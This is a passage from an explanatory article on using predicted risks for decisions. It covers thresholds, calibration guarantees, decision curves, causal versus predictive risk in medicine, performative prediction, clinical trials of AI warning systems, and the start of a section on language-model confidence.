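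B also depends on how much the action helps, which the predicted risk doesn't measure. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks but causes an equally harmful side effect in 1% of people who take it. Among people with a 10% risk of a heart attack, the drug prevents one attack and causes one side effect per 100 people, so the threshold is 10%. If the drug prevented 20% of heart attacks, the threshold would be 5%.

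When it is hard to estimate how bad each kind of mistake is, doctors can choose a threshold based on the mistakes they would accept. A doctor who would do at most ten biopsies to find one dangerous cancer has a threshold of 10%. This implies that the doctor considers missing such a cancer nine times as bad as doing a needless biopsy.

### What calibration guarantees

The formula requires the probability of the event, but users have only a model's prediction. Gopalan and Hu prove that if the model is calibrated, then whatever the payoffs are, someone who knows only the prediction gets the highest average payoff by treating it as correct. For example, if rain forecasts are calibrated, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.20, so the formula gives the true average payoff of each action over those days. Conversely, if treating the predictions as correct is the best policy for every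 possible decision, the model must be calibrated.

Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, call this guarantee "no regrets". They pair it with a second one, "no surprises", which means that the average loss equals the loss a user would calculate from the predictions. The user can therefore estimate the loss before any outcomes are known. For someone who takes an umbrella at forecasts of 0.1 or above, Model A's forecasts give

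400 × 0.05 × 0.9 + (300 × 0.80 + 200 × 0.60 + 100 × 0.20) × 0.1 = 18 + 38 = 56

which is exactly the loss in the table. In the same way, as ICLR Blogposts explains, a bank with a calibrated model can estimate its profit from a lending rule before any borrower defaults. It can even set the cut-off without data on its customers, using only its profit from a repaid loan and its loss from a default.

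A miscalibrated model can give a user the wrong idea of how much they will lose without leading them to worse choices. In an example from Höltgen, carrying an umbrella needlessly is a loss of 1 and getting wet is a loss of 3, so the threshold for taking the umbrella is a 0.25 probability of rain. At this threshold, a user takes the umbrella on the same 300 days and loses 380 in total, whether they rely on Model A or on Model B, whose forecasts are too extreme. But someone relying on Model B would have expected to lose only 196.

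At a threshold of 0.5, Model B also leads to regrets, because its user takes the umbrella on the 200 days with a forecast of 0.55, although it rains on only 40% of them. In *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities*, Flores and colleagues suggest that a model may need good calibration only around the thresholds that people will use. Errors elsewhere don't change the choice if each prediction stays on the correct side of the threshold, but they still distort estimates of the total loss.

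### Deciding which answers to withhold

Neither guarantee means that a calibrated model is useful for telling cases apart. ICLR Blogposts shows this with an image classifier that is right about half of its images and three perfectly calibrated models that predict whether each answer is correct. The user withholds the less certain half of the answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1 point, a wrong answer loses 1 point and a withheld answer scores 0, so the threshold for giving an answer is 0.5.

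| Confidence in the two halves of the images | Accuracy of the answers given | Points per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 50%, with no basis for choosing | 0 |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 60% | 100 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 80% | 300 |

The first model is another constant predictor. The two halves also contain different images in the second and third models, because the third better separates right answers from wrong ones.

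This is compatible with the guarantee, which applies to different ways of using the same predictions. Someone with only the first model expects 0 points, gets 0 points and could not do better with that model's predictions. The guarantee doesn't apply to switching to the third model, which earns 300 points because it discriminates better.

A fourth model gives a confidence of 0.9 to the half of cases where the classifier is right 80% of the time, and 0.7 to the half where it is right 20% of the time. It is badly calibrated, but a cut-off of 0.8 still selects the better half and gives 80% accuracy. The user needs labelled cases to find that cut-off. Someone who wanted 80% accuracy and trusted the confidences would keep every answer, because the average confidence is 0.8, and would get only 50%. Users with labelled cases can choose a threshold for any model that ranks cases well, but those without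 them have to rely on calibration.

Some researchers doubt that calibration has much value beyond this. Höltgen quotes Perdomo and Recht, who argued in 2025 that calibration is useful mainly for communication, because it gives everyone the same interpretation of a number. Höltgen replies that if two models discriminate equally well, the calibrated one leads to better decisions. This holds for models A and B at a threshold of 0.5, but at 0.25 they lead to identical choices, so the practical value of calibration depends on the decision.

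### Net benefit and decision curves

Net benefit measures how useful a model is for a particular decision. If a model flags TP people who have the event and FP people who don't, out of n people in total, its net benefit at a threshold t is

TP/n − (FP/n) × t / (1 − t)

The threshold formula makes t / (1 − t) equal to C / B, the harm of a false alarm divided by the benefit of a true one. Net benefit is therefore measured in true positives. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding 7 people with the event per 100 people, with no false alarms.

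Vickers and colleagues give the example of men with raised PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer. Of every 100 such men, 10 have a high-grade cancer, the kind that benefits from early treatment. A further test has a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 4 of the 10 men with a high-grade cancer and 9 of the 90 without one. Doctors could biopsy everyone, no one, or only the flagged men.

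| Threshold | Weight of a needless biopsy | Net benefit per 100 men: flagged men | Everyone | No one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1/19 | 3.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 1/9 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1/4 | 1.8 | −12.5 | 0 |

At a threshold of 10%, using the test is the best policy. For every 100 men, it spares 81 men without high-grade cancer a biopsy but misses 6 cancers, compared with a biopsy for everyone. At this threshold, a missed cancer counts as much as 9 needless biopsies, so the net gain is 81 − 54 = 27 needless biopsies avoided. At a threshold of 5%, a missed cancer counts as much as 19 needless biopsies, and biopsying everyone is better.

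*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) explains these comparisons with two event rates. Using a model is better than treating no one if the event rate among flagged people is above the threshold, and better than treating everyone if the rate among unflagged people is below it. In the prostate example, 4 of the 13 flagged men (31%) and 6 of the 87 unflagged men (6.9%) have high-grade cancer. Following the test is therefore the best of the three policies at any threshold between 6.9% and 31%.

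A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold, with one line for each policy. The horizontal axis covers the thresholds that reasonable doctors and patients might choose, which in this example go up to 20%. If a model's line is the highest over the whole range, the model is worth using no matter which of those thresholds a patient prefers. *Developing a practical machine learning model to predict post implantation syndrome* (2026) reports the net benefit of a real model, which predicts a complication of surgery on the aorta. At a threshold of 20%, the model's net benefit in a later group of patients was 5.9 per 100 patients, compared with −4.0 for treating everyone.

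The "no regrets" guarantee applies to every way of using a model's predictions, including ignoring them and treating everyone or no one. A calibrated model therefore can't do worse on average than either policy. The guarantee doesn't cover miscalibrated models. A model that underestimates risk leaves some high-risk people untreated, and at low thresholds it may do worse than treating everyone. Vickers and colleagues cite a prostate model with this fault. At high thresholds, a model that overestimates risk can do worse than treating no one.

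A model can beat both policies without leading to the best decisions. At a threshold of 0.5, Model B passes both of Hoessly's checks, since it rains on 53% of the days with forecasts above 0.5 and on 11% of the others. But its user could do better by taking an umbrella only when the forecast is above 0.6.

### Criticisms of net benefit

The main criticism of net benefit is that it depends on a threshold that may be unjustified. Hoessly warns that the result is arbitrary unless the threshold reflects the real harms and benefits of a specific action. Vickers and colleagues reply that no one can act on a predicted probability without a threshold. If neither doctor nor patient can judge whether a 40% risk of cancer is high enough for a biopsy, the model can't help them decide. Vickers and colleagues also recommend agreeing on a range of reasonable thresholds, so that nobody has to defend an exact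 value.

This is a good reply as long as analysts choose the range of thresholds before they see the curve. Some instead look for the thresholds where their model does best and recommend those to patients, which Vickers and colleagues call a fundamental misunderstanding. *Seven Common Errors in Decision Curve Analysis* also criticizes plotting a wide range of thresholds that nobody would use for the decision.

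Another criticism is that most published decision curves have no confidence intervals. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues, in *Decision curve analysis*, answer that someone who is forced to choose should take the option with the highest expected benefit, whatever its p-value. If one bus takes 30 minutes on average and another takes 35, a person in a hurry should take the first, even if the difference isn't statistically significant. But a hospital can usually wait for more data before spending time and money on a new model, so it needs to know how uncertain the benefit is. The 2019 guide accepts that confidence intervals can help show whether more research is needed, and Hoessly recommends reporting the uncertainty.

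Supporters of decision curves have in turn criticized the Brier score for giving weight to thresholds that no doctor would use. Flores, Schiff and colleagues show that this happens because the score is, apart from a constant factor, a model's average loss over all thresholds from 0 to 1, weighted equally. They propose a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%, which would suit developers who don't know exactly which threshold users will choose.

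### When a model is only roughly calibrated

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so users also need to know a model's calibration decision loss, the most that anyone with payoffs between 0 and 1 could lose per decision by trusting the predictions anyway. Gopalan and Hu give limits for it in terms of the expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

Model B's ECE is 0.092, so its calibration decision loss is between 0.008 and 0.184. Suppose someone gets 1 point for each correct guess of "rain" or "dry". On the 200 days when Model B forecasts a 0.55 chance of rain, they guess "rain" and are right on 80. Guessing "dry" on those days would have been right on 120, so following the model loses them 40 points over 1,000 days, or 0.04 per day. The calibration decision loss is therefore at least 0.04.

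The limits are far apart because the loss depends on how many predictions are close to the user's threshold. Gopalan and Hu illustrate this with two kinds of model, each given an ECE of 0.05 here. The first predicts 0.50 for every case, but the event happens in 55% of them. For someone with a threshold just above 0.50, every decision is wrong, and the calibration decision loss is 0.10. The second spreads its predictions across the scale, and each is 0.05 too high. Whatever the threshold, only about 5% of cases are on the wrong side of it and the loss from each is small, so the calibration decision loss is only about 0.0025.

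In general, no finite sample is enough to estimate calibration decision loss reliably. Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues solve this by allowing the user only monotone corrections, which never reverse the order of two predictions. For a yes-or-no choice, the resulting measure is the most a user could gain by moving the threshold. Model B's user, for example, recovers all 40 points by guessing "rain" only at forecasts above 0.6. Analysts can estimate this measure efficiently.

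The same work gives a theoretical reason to trust isotonic regression, which recalibrates predictions by fitting a step function that never decreases. With enough data, its output does nearly as well as the best monotone correction for every such decision at once, so developers don't need to know what users will decide. Recalibration using bins with equal numbers of predictions has a similar guarantee.

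A low smooth calibration error, by contrast, does not protect users by itself. Suppose the model in the earlier example instead gave 0.501 to cases without the event and 0.499 to cases with it. Its smooth calibration error would still be tiny, but someone using a threshold of 0.5 would make the wrong choice every time. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (2026) shows that adding random noise to the predictions restores some protection. In this example, noise of a few percentage points would make the choices nearly random, so about half would be right. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) aims for measures that limit the loss for every decision maker and that analysts can estimate from small samples.

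### Do expected payoffs add up to real ones?

All these guarantees concern averages over a population, but people make a limited number of decisions. Höltgen proves a guarantee for any finite series of decisions, provided that the predictions add up to the number of events within each group of cases with the same payoff at stake. The expected payoffs then add up exactly to the total payoff the person gets. If two policies both meet this condition, the one with the higher expected total also has the higher actual total.

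The umbrella example with a threshold of 0.25 shows what happens when the condition fails. Model B's forecasts add up to 34 rainy days among the 700 without an umbrella, but it rains on 80. For the 300 days with an umbrella, they add up to 206 rainy days, but it rains on 160. The 46 extra rainy days without an umbrella add 138 to the loss, and the 46 extra dry days with one add 46, which accounts for the whole difference between the expected loss of 196 and the actual loss of 380.

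If the payoffs of taking or leaving an umbrella are the same every day, ordinary calibration is enough to compare all policies that take it when the predicted probability of rain is above some threshold. If getting wet is worse on windy days or workdays, the predicted probabilities for each of those groups must also add up to the number of rainy days in it. Comparing every possible combination of daily choices would require perfect foresight, since the best combination is to take the umbrella on exactly the days when it rains.

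The result does not help justify a single high-stakes choice. In a group of one case, the event either happens or doesn't, so the observed frequency is 0 or 1 and can't match a predicted risk of 87%. Including the choice in a lifetime of smaller ones doesn't help if none of them has a similar payoff, because the choice still forms a group of its own. A hospital that makes the same decision for thousands of patients can count on the expected total, but each patient gets only one outcome.

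The patient may still have other reasons to maximize the expected payoff, or may prefer a more cautious rule. Höltgen mentions the rule of choosing the action whose worst outcome is least bad, which would mean taking an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0. This rule is extreme because it ignores how likely the worst outcome is. It also gives little guidance when both surgery and waiting could end in death.

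### When a threshold is the wrong rule

The threshold formula treats each decision separately, but a hospital may not have room for everyone above the threshold. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) considers an intensive care unit with three free beds. Suppose the threshold for admission is 20% and five patients have risks of 90%, 70%, 50%, 40% and 30%. If admission would help each of them equally should the event occur, the beds should go to the three patients at highest risk. The model's theoretical net benefit counts all five, so Singh and colleagues calculate a "realized net benefit" that includes only the benefit the hospital can deliver.

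The hospital might also convert surgical beds, which makes each needless admission worse. If this raises the threshold for a converted bed to 35%, the hospital should convert one for the patient with a 40% risk but not for the patient with a 30% risk. When the number of places is fixed, only the ranking determines who gets one, so recalibration that preserves the ranking doesn't change who is admitted.

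Payoffs can also differ between people. Vickers and colleagues describe a patient with young children who wants to find any dangerous cancer early, and another who dislikes invasive procedures. The first has a lower threshold for a biopsy, so the same predicted risk can justify a biopsy for the first patient but not the second. For such decisions, Wynants and colleagues recommend giving patients the risk itself instead of a label such as "high risk". *The continuous net benefit* extends decision curves to groups whose members have different thresholds by averaging over a range of thresholds.

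If these patients compete for one place, ranking them by risk can be a mistake. Suppose one has a 30% risk and would gain 2 points from treatment if the event occurred, while another has a 10% risk and would gain 10. Each would lose 0.5 points from treatment if the event did not occur. The expected gain is 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.25 points for the first and 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 for the second, so the patient with the lower risk should get the place.

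Finally, some actions may be wrong even when the expected payoff favors them. Philosophers of law discuss a case in which 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and nobody can tell which one refused to join. Each prisoner has a perfectly calibrated 99% probability of guilt. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, the formula gives a threshold of 10/11, or about 91%, so the expected payoff favors convicting all 100. Yet many people believe a court should not convict anyone on this probability alone.

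Giving a wrongful conviction more weight doesn't solve the problem, because any finite weight gives a threshold below 100%, and the probability of guilt would exceed that threshold in a large enough yard with one innocent prisoner. A common explanation is that defendants have a right to be judged on evidence of what they did themselves, rather than on how often people in the same group are guilty. This objection is strongest against punishment and much weaker against using a predicted risk to offer someone a follow-up appointment, which they can refuse.

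## Does a predicted risk say what an intervention would change?

A predicted risk doesn't show how much a treatment would change that risk. A model learns the risk of death from patients who received the usual care of their time, and its predictions may stop being right if that care changes. To choose a treatment, a doctor needs two other numbers, the risk with the treatment and the risk without it. A calibrated rain forecast stays right whatever its user decides because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the chance of rain, whereas doctors treat patients in order to change their risk.

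### Risk under current practice and risk if we act

With death as the event Y, a model trained on past records estimates

P(Y = 1 | X)

which is the share of patients with features X who die under current practice, where some get the treatment and others don't. Let A be 1 for treatment and 0 for no treatment. The decision depends on

P(Y = 1 | X, do(A = 0)) − P(Y = 1 | X, do(A = 1))

The first term is the share who would die if we treated none of the patients with these features, and the second is the share who would die if we treated all of them. The difference between them is the benefit of treatment. The "do" means we set the treatment ourselves instead of observing what doctors chose.

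In this invented example, the four groups are equally large, and chance decides who gets treated within each group.

| Group | Treated now | Risk if untreated | Risk if treated | Predicted risk under current practice | Deaths prevented per 100 treated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced disease | 50% | 70% | 66% | 68% | 4 |
| Moderate disease | 50% | 30% | 20% | 25% | 10 |
| Acute infection | 90% | 50% | 20% | 23% | 30 |
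| Mild disease | 0% | 10% | 9% | 10% | 1 |

The predictions are perfectly calibrated, but patients with an acute infection, who gain most from treatment, rank third in predicted risk. Their predicted risk is low because most of them already get a treatment that works. If the hospital treated only the two groups with the highest predictions, deaths from acute infection would rise from 23 to 50 per 100 patients.

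Treating the patients at highest risk first is a good rule when the benefit grows with the risk. For example, the earlier hypothetical drug that prevents 10% of heart attacks would prevent four times as many among people with a 40% risk as among the same number of people with a 10% risk. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, warn that the benefit doesn't always grow with the risk. Their example is ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. It may save the lives of some patients with a high risk of death, but it is futile for others.

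Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, object to the claim that prediction models without a causal basis are futile or harmful. They reply that such models have a different purpose, predicting a person's probability of the outcome. This is a fair defense of models used to tell patients what to expect under usual care, or to guide a treatment known to help high-risk patients most. It doesn't cover models used to decide who gets a treatment when nobody knows how the benefit varies with the risk.

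### Asthma and pneumonia

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project from the mid-1990s in which researchers nearly made this mistake. They wanted to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit the high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUROC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression.

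Another system in the project learned rules that people could read, including one that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real in the data. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent patients with both conditions straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they were less likely to die than the general population. The researchers did not test this explanation.

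Suppose 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 25% would die without it. A model trained on the records predicts a 5% risk of death for them, well below the overall death rate of 11% in one of the project's datasets. The prediction is right as long as hospitals keep sending these patients to intensive care. But a hospital that uses the prediction to decide whom to admit would send them home, where their risk is five times as high as predicted.

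Testing the model on new patients from the same hospitals would not reveal the danger, because those with asthma would also have received intensive care. The model could even pass a calibration test restricted to patients with asthma. In a 2022 talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it for treatment decisions. An insurer wants to know what will happen under usual care, and the model predicts that.

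The project's researchers chose logistic regression over the neural networks. The regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it. They assumed the neural networks had learned the same pattern, and they could have corrected that too. They were more worried that the networks might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed. For example, if pregnant women also received more aggressive care, a network might recommend sending them home.

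Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, using a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Its AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than logistic regression at 0.843, and doctors could inspect every curve. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain did too, perhaps for the same reason.

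The researchers suggest deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand so that asthma raises the risk. Deleting it gives patients with asthma the same risk as otherwise similar patients without it, which may still be too low. Part of the pattern might also remain in the terms for other features, such as wheezing. If nearly every patient with asthma received intensive care, the records can't show what the risk would be without that care.

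### Harmful predictions that come true

A model can also cause the outcomes it predicts. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, imagine a hospital that gives radiotherapy to all patients with end-stage cancer but wants to treat fewer because of side effects. It decides to keep treating only those with the best chance of surviving six months. A model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumors die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, and in this example slow-growing ones don't respond at all.

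The example has no numbers, so suppose there are 500 patients with each kind of tumor. Of those with slow-growing tumors, 60% survive six months whether or not they get radiotherapy. Of those with fast-growing tumors, 40% survive with it and 20% without it.

| Policy | Survivors, slow-growing | Survivors, fast-growing | All survivors | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 300 of 500 | 200 of 500 | 500 | 0.60 |
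| Treat only slow-growing tumors | 300 of 500 | 100 of 500 | 400 | 0.71 |

When a model gives only two different predictions, its AUROC is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here sensitivity is the share of survivors who had slow-growing tumors, and specificity is the share of the dead who had fast-growing ones. Both are 0.60 under the old policy. Under the new one they are 300/400 = 0.75 and 400/600 = 0.67, which average 0.71. The model's discrimination improves even though 100 more patients die under the new policy, because survival now differs more between patients with slow-growing tumors and those with fast-growing ones.

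Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove, for a simple setting, when using a model to decide treatment harms patients without lowering the model's AUROC. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one, and the mix of patients stays the same. If the hospital now treats only patients with a good prognosis, and the treatment never lowers anyone's chance of a good outcome, the AUROC cannot fall. The policy is harmful if the hospital used to treat everyone and the patients it now leaves untreated would have benefited.

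In the same setting, someone who knows the old policy can tell from the change in AUROC whether the model helped or harmed patients.

| Who gets treated now | Who got treated before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good prognosis | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good prognosis | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients with a poor prognosis | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
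| Patients with a poor prognosis | No one | Harm | Benefit |

Real hospitals rarely treat everyone or no one, so the table is more useful as a warning against treating a high AUROC as evidence of benefit than as a tool for judging real models. In simulations with a range of plausible treatment effects, the AUROC of harmful models sometimes rose by more than 0.1, as in the radiotherapy example.

A calibration check would have revealed the change, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumors but only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after the hospital starts using it hasn't changed anyone's chance of the outcome. Their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes too far, because treatments have other effects. If the hospital had stopped treating the slow-growing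 tumors instead, survival would have stayed the same and the model would have stayed calibrated, but 500 patients would have avoided the side effects.

Retraining a model on outcomes that its predictions influenced can hide the harm those predictions caused. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts a 9% chance of survival for patients with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so it excludes these patients, and more of them die. When developers retrain the model on the new records, the prediction falls to 0%. The updated model fits the data, and the exclusion now looks even more justified.

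### Successful warnings that look wrong

Acting on a prediction can also prevent the predicted outcome. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a dangerous drop in blood pressure within six hours for patients with sepsis. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk, and doctors respond to the predictions by giving fluids and drugs that halve it. Only 20 patients then have the drop in blood pressure. A calibration plot shows a predicted risk of 40% and an observed frequency of 20%, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk.

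If the hospital recalibrates the model on these patients, the model will predict 20%. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, they will stop treating such patients, and the frequency of the outcome will return to 40%. The recalibration methods for a change of population assume that the new outcomes show the risk the model should predict, but here they show the risk after treatment.

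Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this effect might help explain disappointing results such as those of the first Epic sepsis model at Michigan, but the developer of a bad model could give the same explanation. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend recording how often doctors follow a model's recommendations. If doctors rarely follow them, prevention can't explain much of the gap between predictions and outcomes. If they often do, prevention may explain the gap, but only a comparison with similar patients treated without the model can confirm it.

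### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that influence their own outcomes. In one example, a bank charges higher interest to customers with a higher predicted risk of default, and the higher interest makes them more likely to default.

Suppose that when the bank predicts a default risk p for a group of customers, a fraction 0.10 + 0.5p of them default. At first, everyone pays the lowest interest rate and 10% default. A model trained on these data predicts 10%, the bank raises its rates accordingly, and 15% default. A retrained model predicts 15%, and 17.5% default. With further retraining, the prediction and the default rate both approach 20%, where they are equal and retraining no longer changes them.

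Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable. Write L(m, m′) for the average loss of model m′ on the data that arise when people use model m. A model m is stable if

L(m, m) ≤ L(m, m′) for every other model m′

so no other model does better on the data that m produces. It is performatively optimal if

L(m, m) ≤ L(m′, m′) for every other model m′

which means that no other model would do better on the data that it would itself produce.

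In the bank example, the stable prediction of 20% has a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. If the bank predicted 0% for everyone, 10% would default and the Brier score would be 0.10, the lowest possible here. The optimal model is therefore miscalibrated. The stable model is calibrated even though its own predictions cause half of the defaults. In other cases, the optimal model might make outcomes worse, because nearly certain outcomes are easy to predict.

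Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining reaches a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and outcomes respond only weakly to changes in the model. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close to each other. The sepsis example breaks these conditions because treatment depends on a threshold, so a small change in the prediction can double the risk. With retraining, the prediction in that example alternates between 40% and 20% forever.

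*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) proves that calibrated predictions are nevertheless always possible if the model can randomize between predictions. In the sepsis example, it could give each patient either 29.9% or 30.1%, with equal chances. Doctors would then treat half of the patients. The drop in blood pressure would occur in 20% of the treated patients and 40% of the others, or 30% overall, so the predictions would pass any calibration test that can't separate 29.9% from 30.1%. But half of the patients would go without a treatment that halves their risk.

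Perdomo's example shows that predictions can be calibrated and still be as inaccurate as possible. In it, the chance of an event is one percentage point above any prediction up to 50% and one point below any higher prediction. Calibrated predictions therefore have to stay around 50%, which gives a Brier score of about 0.25, whereas a prediction of 0% or 100% would be right 99% of the time and score 0.01. A stable model's predictions fit the world in which people use it, but that world may be worse and harder to predict than the one another model would have produced.

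### Estimating the effect of treatment

One remedy is to predict the risk under a named treatment policy, such as "the risk of death within a year if this patient does not take the drug". Adding the treatment to the model's inputs isn't enough. Suppose a drug has no effect on a disease that kills 10% of patients with the mild form and 40% of patients with the severe form. Doctors give the drug to 80 of 100 mild cases and 20 of 100 severe ones.

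Of the 100 patients who took the drug, 16% died (8 mild and 8 severe cases). Of the 100 who did not, 34% died (2 mild and 32 severe cases). A model given data on who took the drug, but not on how severe the disease was, would predict a 16% risk with the drug and 34% without it. Both predictions are calibrated, but the drug causes none of the 18-point difference. This is confounding, and *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* (2025) cites prescribing a drug only for mild cases as a typical cause.

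If the records include severity, analysts can correct for it. One method, g-computation, fits a model that uses both severity and treatment, then predicts every patient's risk with and without treatment. Here the risk is 10% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones, with or without the drug. Another method, inverse probability weighting, weights each patient by the inverse of their probability of getting the treatment they got. Each severe patient who took the drug counts five times, because only one in five severe patients took it. After weighting, the death rate is 25% both with the drug and without it.

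Both methods depend on three assumptions:

- The records include everything that influenced both the choice of treatment and the outcome.
- Every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each option. The pneumonia records may fail this condition for patients with asthma.
- The treatment in the records is the same as the one that doctors would now give.

*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) applies models of this kind to the records of 4 million people in the UK. The models estimate a person's risk under any combination of preventive treatments and can update it at each visit. The better calibrated of two new versions had an integrated calibration index (an average gap between predicted and observed risks) of 0.001. This is very good, but agreement with recorded outcomes can't confirm the predictions for treatments that people didn't receive. A 2026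 study of prostate cancer, *Predicting disease progression under a "treatment-naive" counterfactual scenario in a competing risks framework*, acknowledges that such estimates rest on untestable assumptions.

A doctor choosing which patients to treat needs to know how much the treatment changes the risk for each kind of patient. This difference between the risks with and without treatment is called the conditional average treatment effect. It is harder to estimate than either risk, because errors in both risks affect the difference and no patient's record shows the outcome both with and without treatment. The best data come from randomized trials, which remove confounding by assigning the treatment at random.

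### Trials of the model itself

Even a good estimate of the benefit doesn't show that using the model will help, because doctors may ignore it or respond badly. Researchers can test this by randomly assigning hospitals or wards to use the model or not, and comparing patient outcomes. Such tests are rare. *FDA-cleared AI devices rarely have patient outcome data* (Shroff, 2026) reports that only 34 of 1,357 AI devices authorized by the FDA were linked to registered prospective trials, and that researchers had evaluated only three on outcomes such as death or readmission.

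One of the most encouraging trials, published in 2025, tested CONCERN, a warning system that analyzes nurses' records and rates each patient green, yellow or red. The researchers randomized 74 hospital units with about 60,000 admissions. NEJM Journal Watch reports that 0.55% of patients died in the hospital in units with the system, compared with 0.95% in the others, or one death fewer for every 250 patients. Stays were also shorter. These raw rates imply a 42% reduction in deaths. Peter Liu's JournalFeed summary gives 35.6%, which is the reduction in instantaneous risk, meaning the rate of death at any given moment of the stay. Death and length of stay were the primary outcomes in the project's plan, according to Columbia DBMI's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)*, so the researchers did not pick them after seeing the results.

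Evidence for sepsis alerts is weaker. In a cluster-randomized trial in Thailand, 68% of patients in the alert group received antibiotics within an hour, compared with about 60% under usual care, according to *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025). Faster treatment is promising but may not reduce deaths. In another study, mortality was 18.7% lower, in relative terms, among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (2026) rates that study at serious risk of bias because staff may respond faster to patients who are more obviously ill or on shifts with more nurses.

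Results also vary between models and study designs. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* (2026), a review of nursing research, includes one trial in which sepsis monitoring lowered mortality and another that found no material effect on sepsis outcomes. In a third study, deaths fell after a hospital introduced a model, but comparison with a control group left the model's effect uncertain. Without that comparison, the hospital might have credited the model with an improvement that would have happened anyway.

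Trials can take years, and by the time they end, patients or treatments may have changed. When a trial isn't feasible, researchers can compare patients just above the model's threshold with those just below it. These patients have almost the same predicted risk, but only those above the threshold trigger the intervention, so a sudden difference in outcomes at the threshold is probably due to the intervention. This design, regression discontinuity, assumes that nothing else changes abruptly at the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction models* (2025) extends the design to models that hospitals update over time. The design measures the effect only for patients near the threshold, so a hospital can use it to judge whether to move the threshold slightly, but not whether patients with much higher predictions benefit.

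## What does a language model's confidence measure?

A sepsis model predicts one event that its developers chose in advance, whereas a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes text in reply to almost any question. People use "confidence" for at least four different numbers about a language model's answers. If someone asks a model who wrote *Frankenstein* and it answers "Mary Shelley", the four numbers for that answer can differ widely because each concerns a different event.

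| Number | How to obtain it | Event it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Read it from the model's calculation | These words come next |
| Stated confidence | Ask the model to write a percentage | The answer is correct, if one takes the words literally |
| Consistency | Ask the question many times and count matching answers | The model gives the same answer again |
| Trained confidence | Train an extra component on questions with known answers | The model answers this question correctly |

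### Why a true answer can have a low token probability

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token in text that people wrote. The probabilities are therefore about which token comes next, not whether the sentence is true. If thousands of web pages repeat a myth, the model can give that myth a high probability.

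The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. This product can be low even when the model almost never gives a wrong answer, because a true answer can have many wordings. The table gives invented probabilities for the *Frankenstein* question.

| Complete answer | Probability |
|---|---|
| Mary Shelley | 0.40 |
| It was Mary Shelley | 0.25 |
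| The author is Mary Shelley | 0.20 |
| Mary Wollstonecraft Shelley | 0.10 |
| Percy Shelley | 0.05 |

None of the five wordings has a probability above 0.40, but the four that name the right author have a combined probability of 0.95. Longer answers have even lower probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of about 0.005. Li, He and Li (2026) point out in *Beyond Calibration* that a language model has no single probability for an answer.

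Multiple-choice questions avoid most of this problem. If the model may reply only with A, B, C or D, each answer has one wording, so the probabilities of the four letters can serve as probabilities of the four answers.

### Asking, repeating and training

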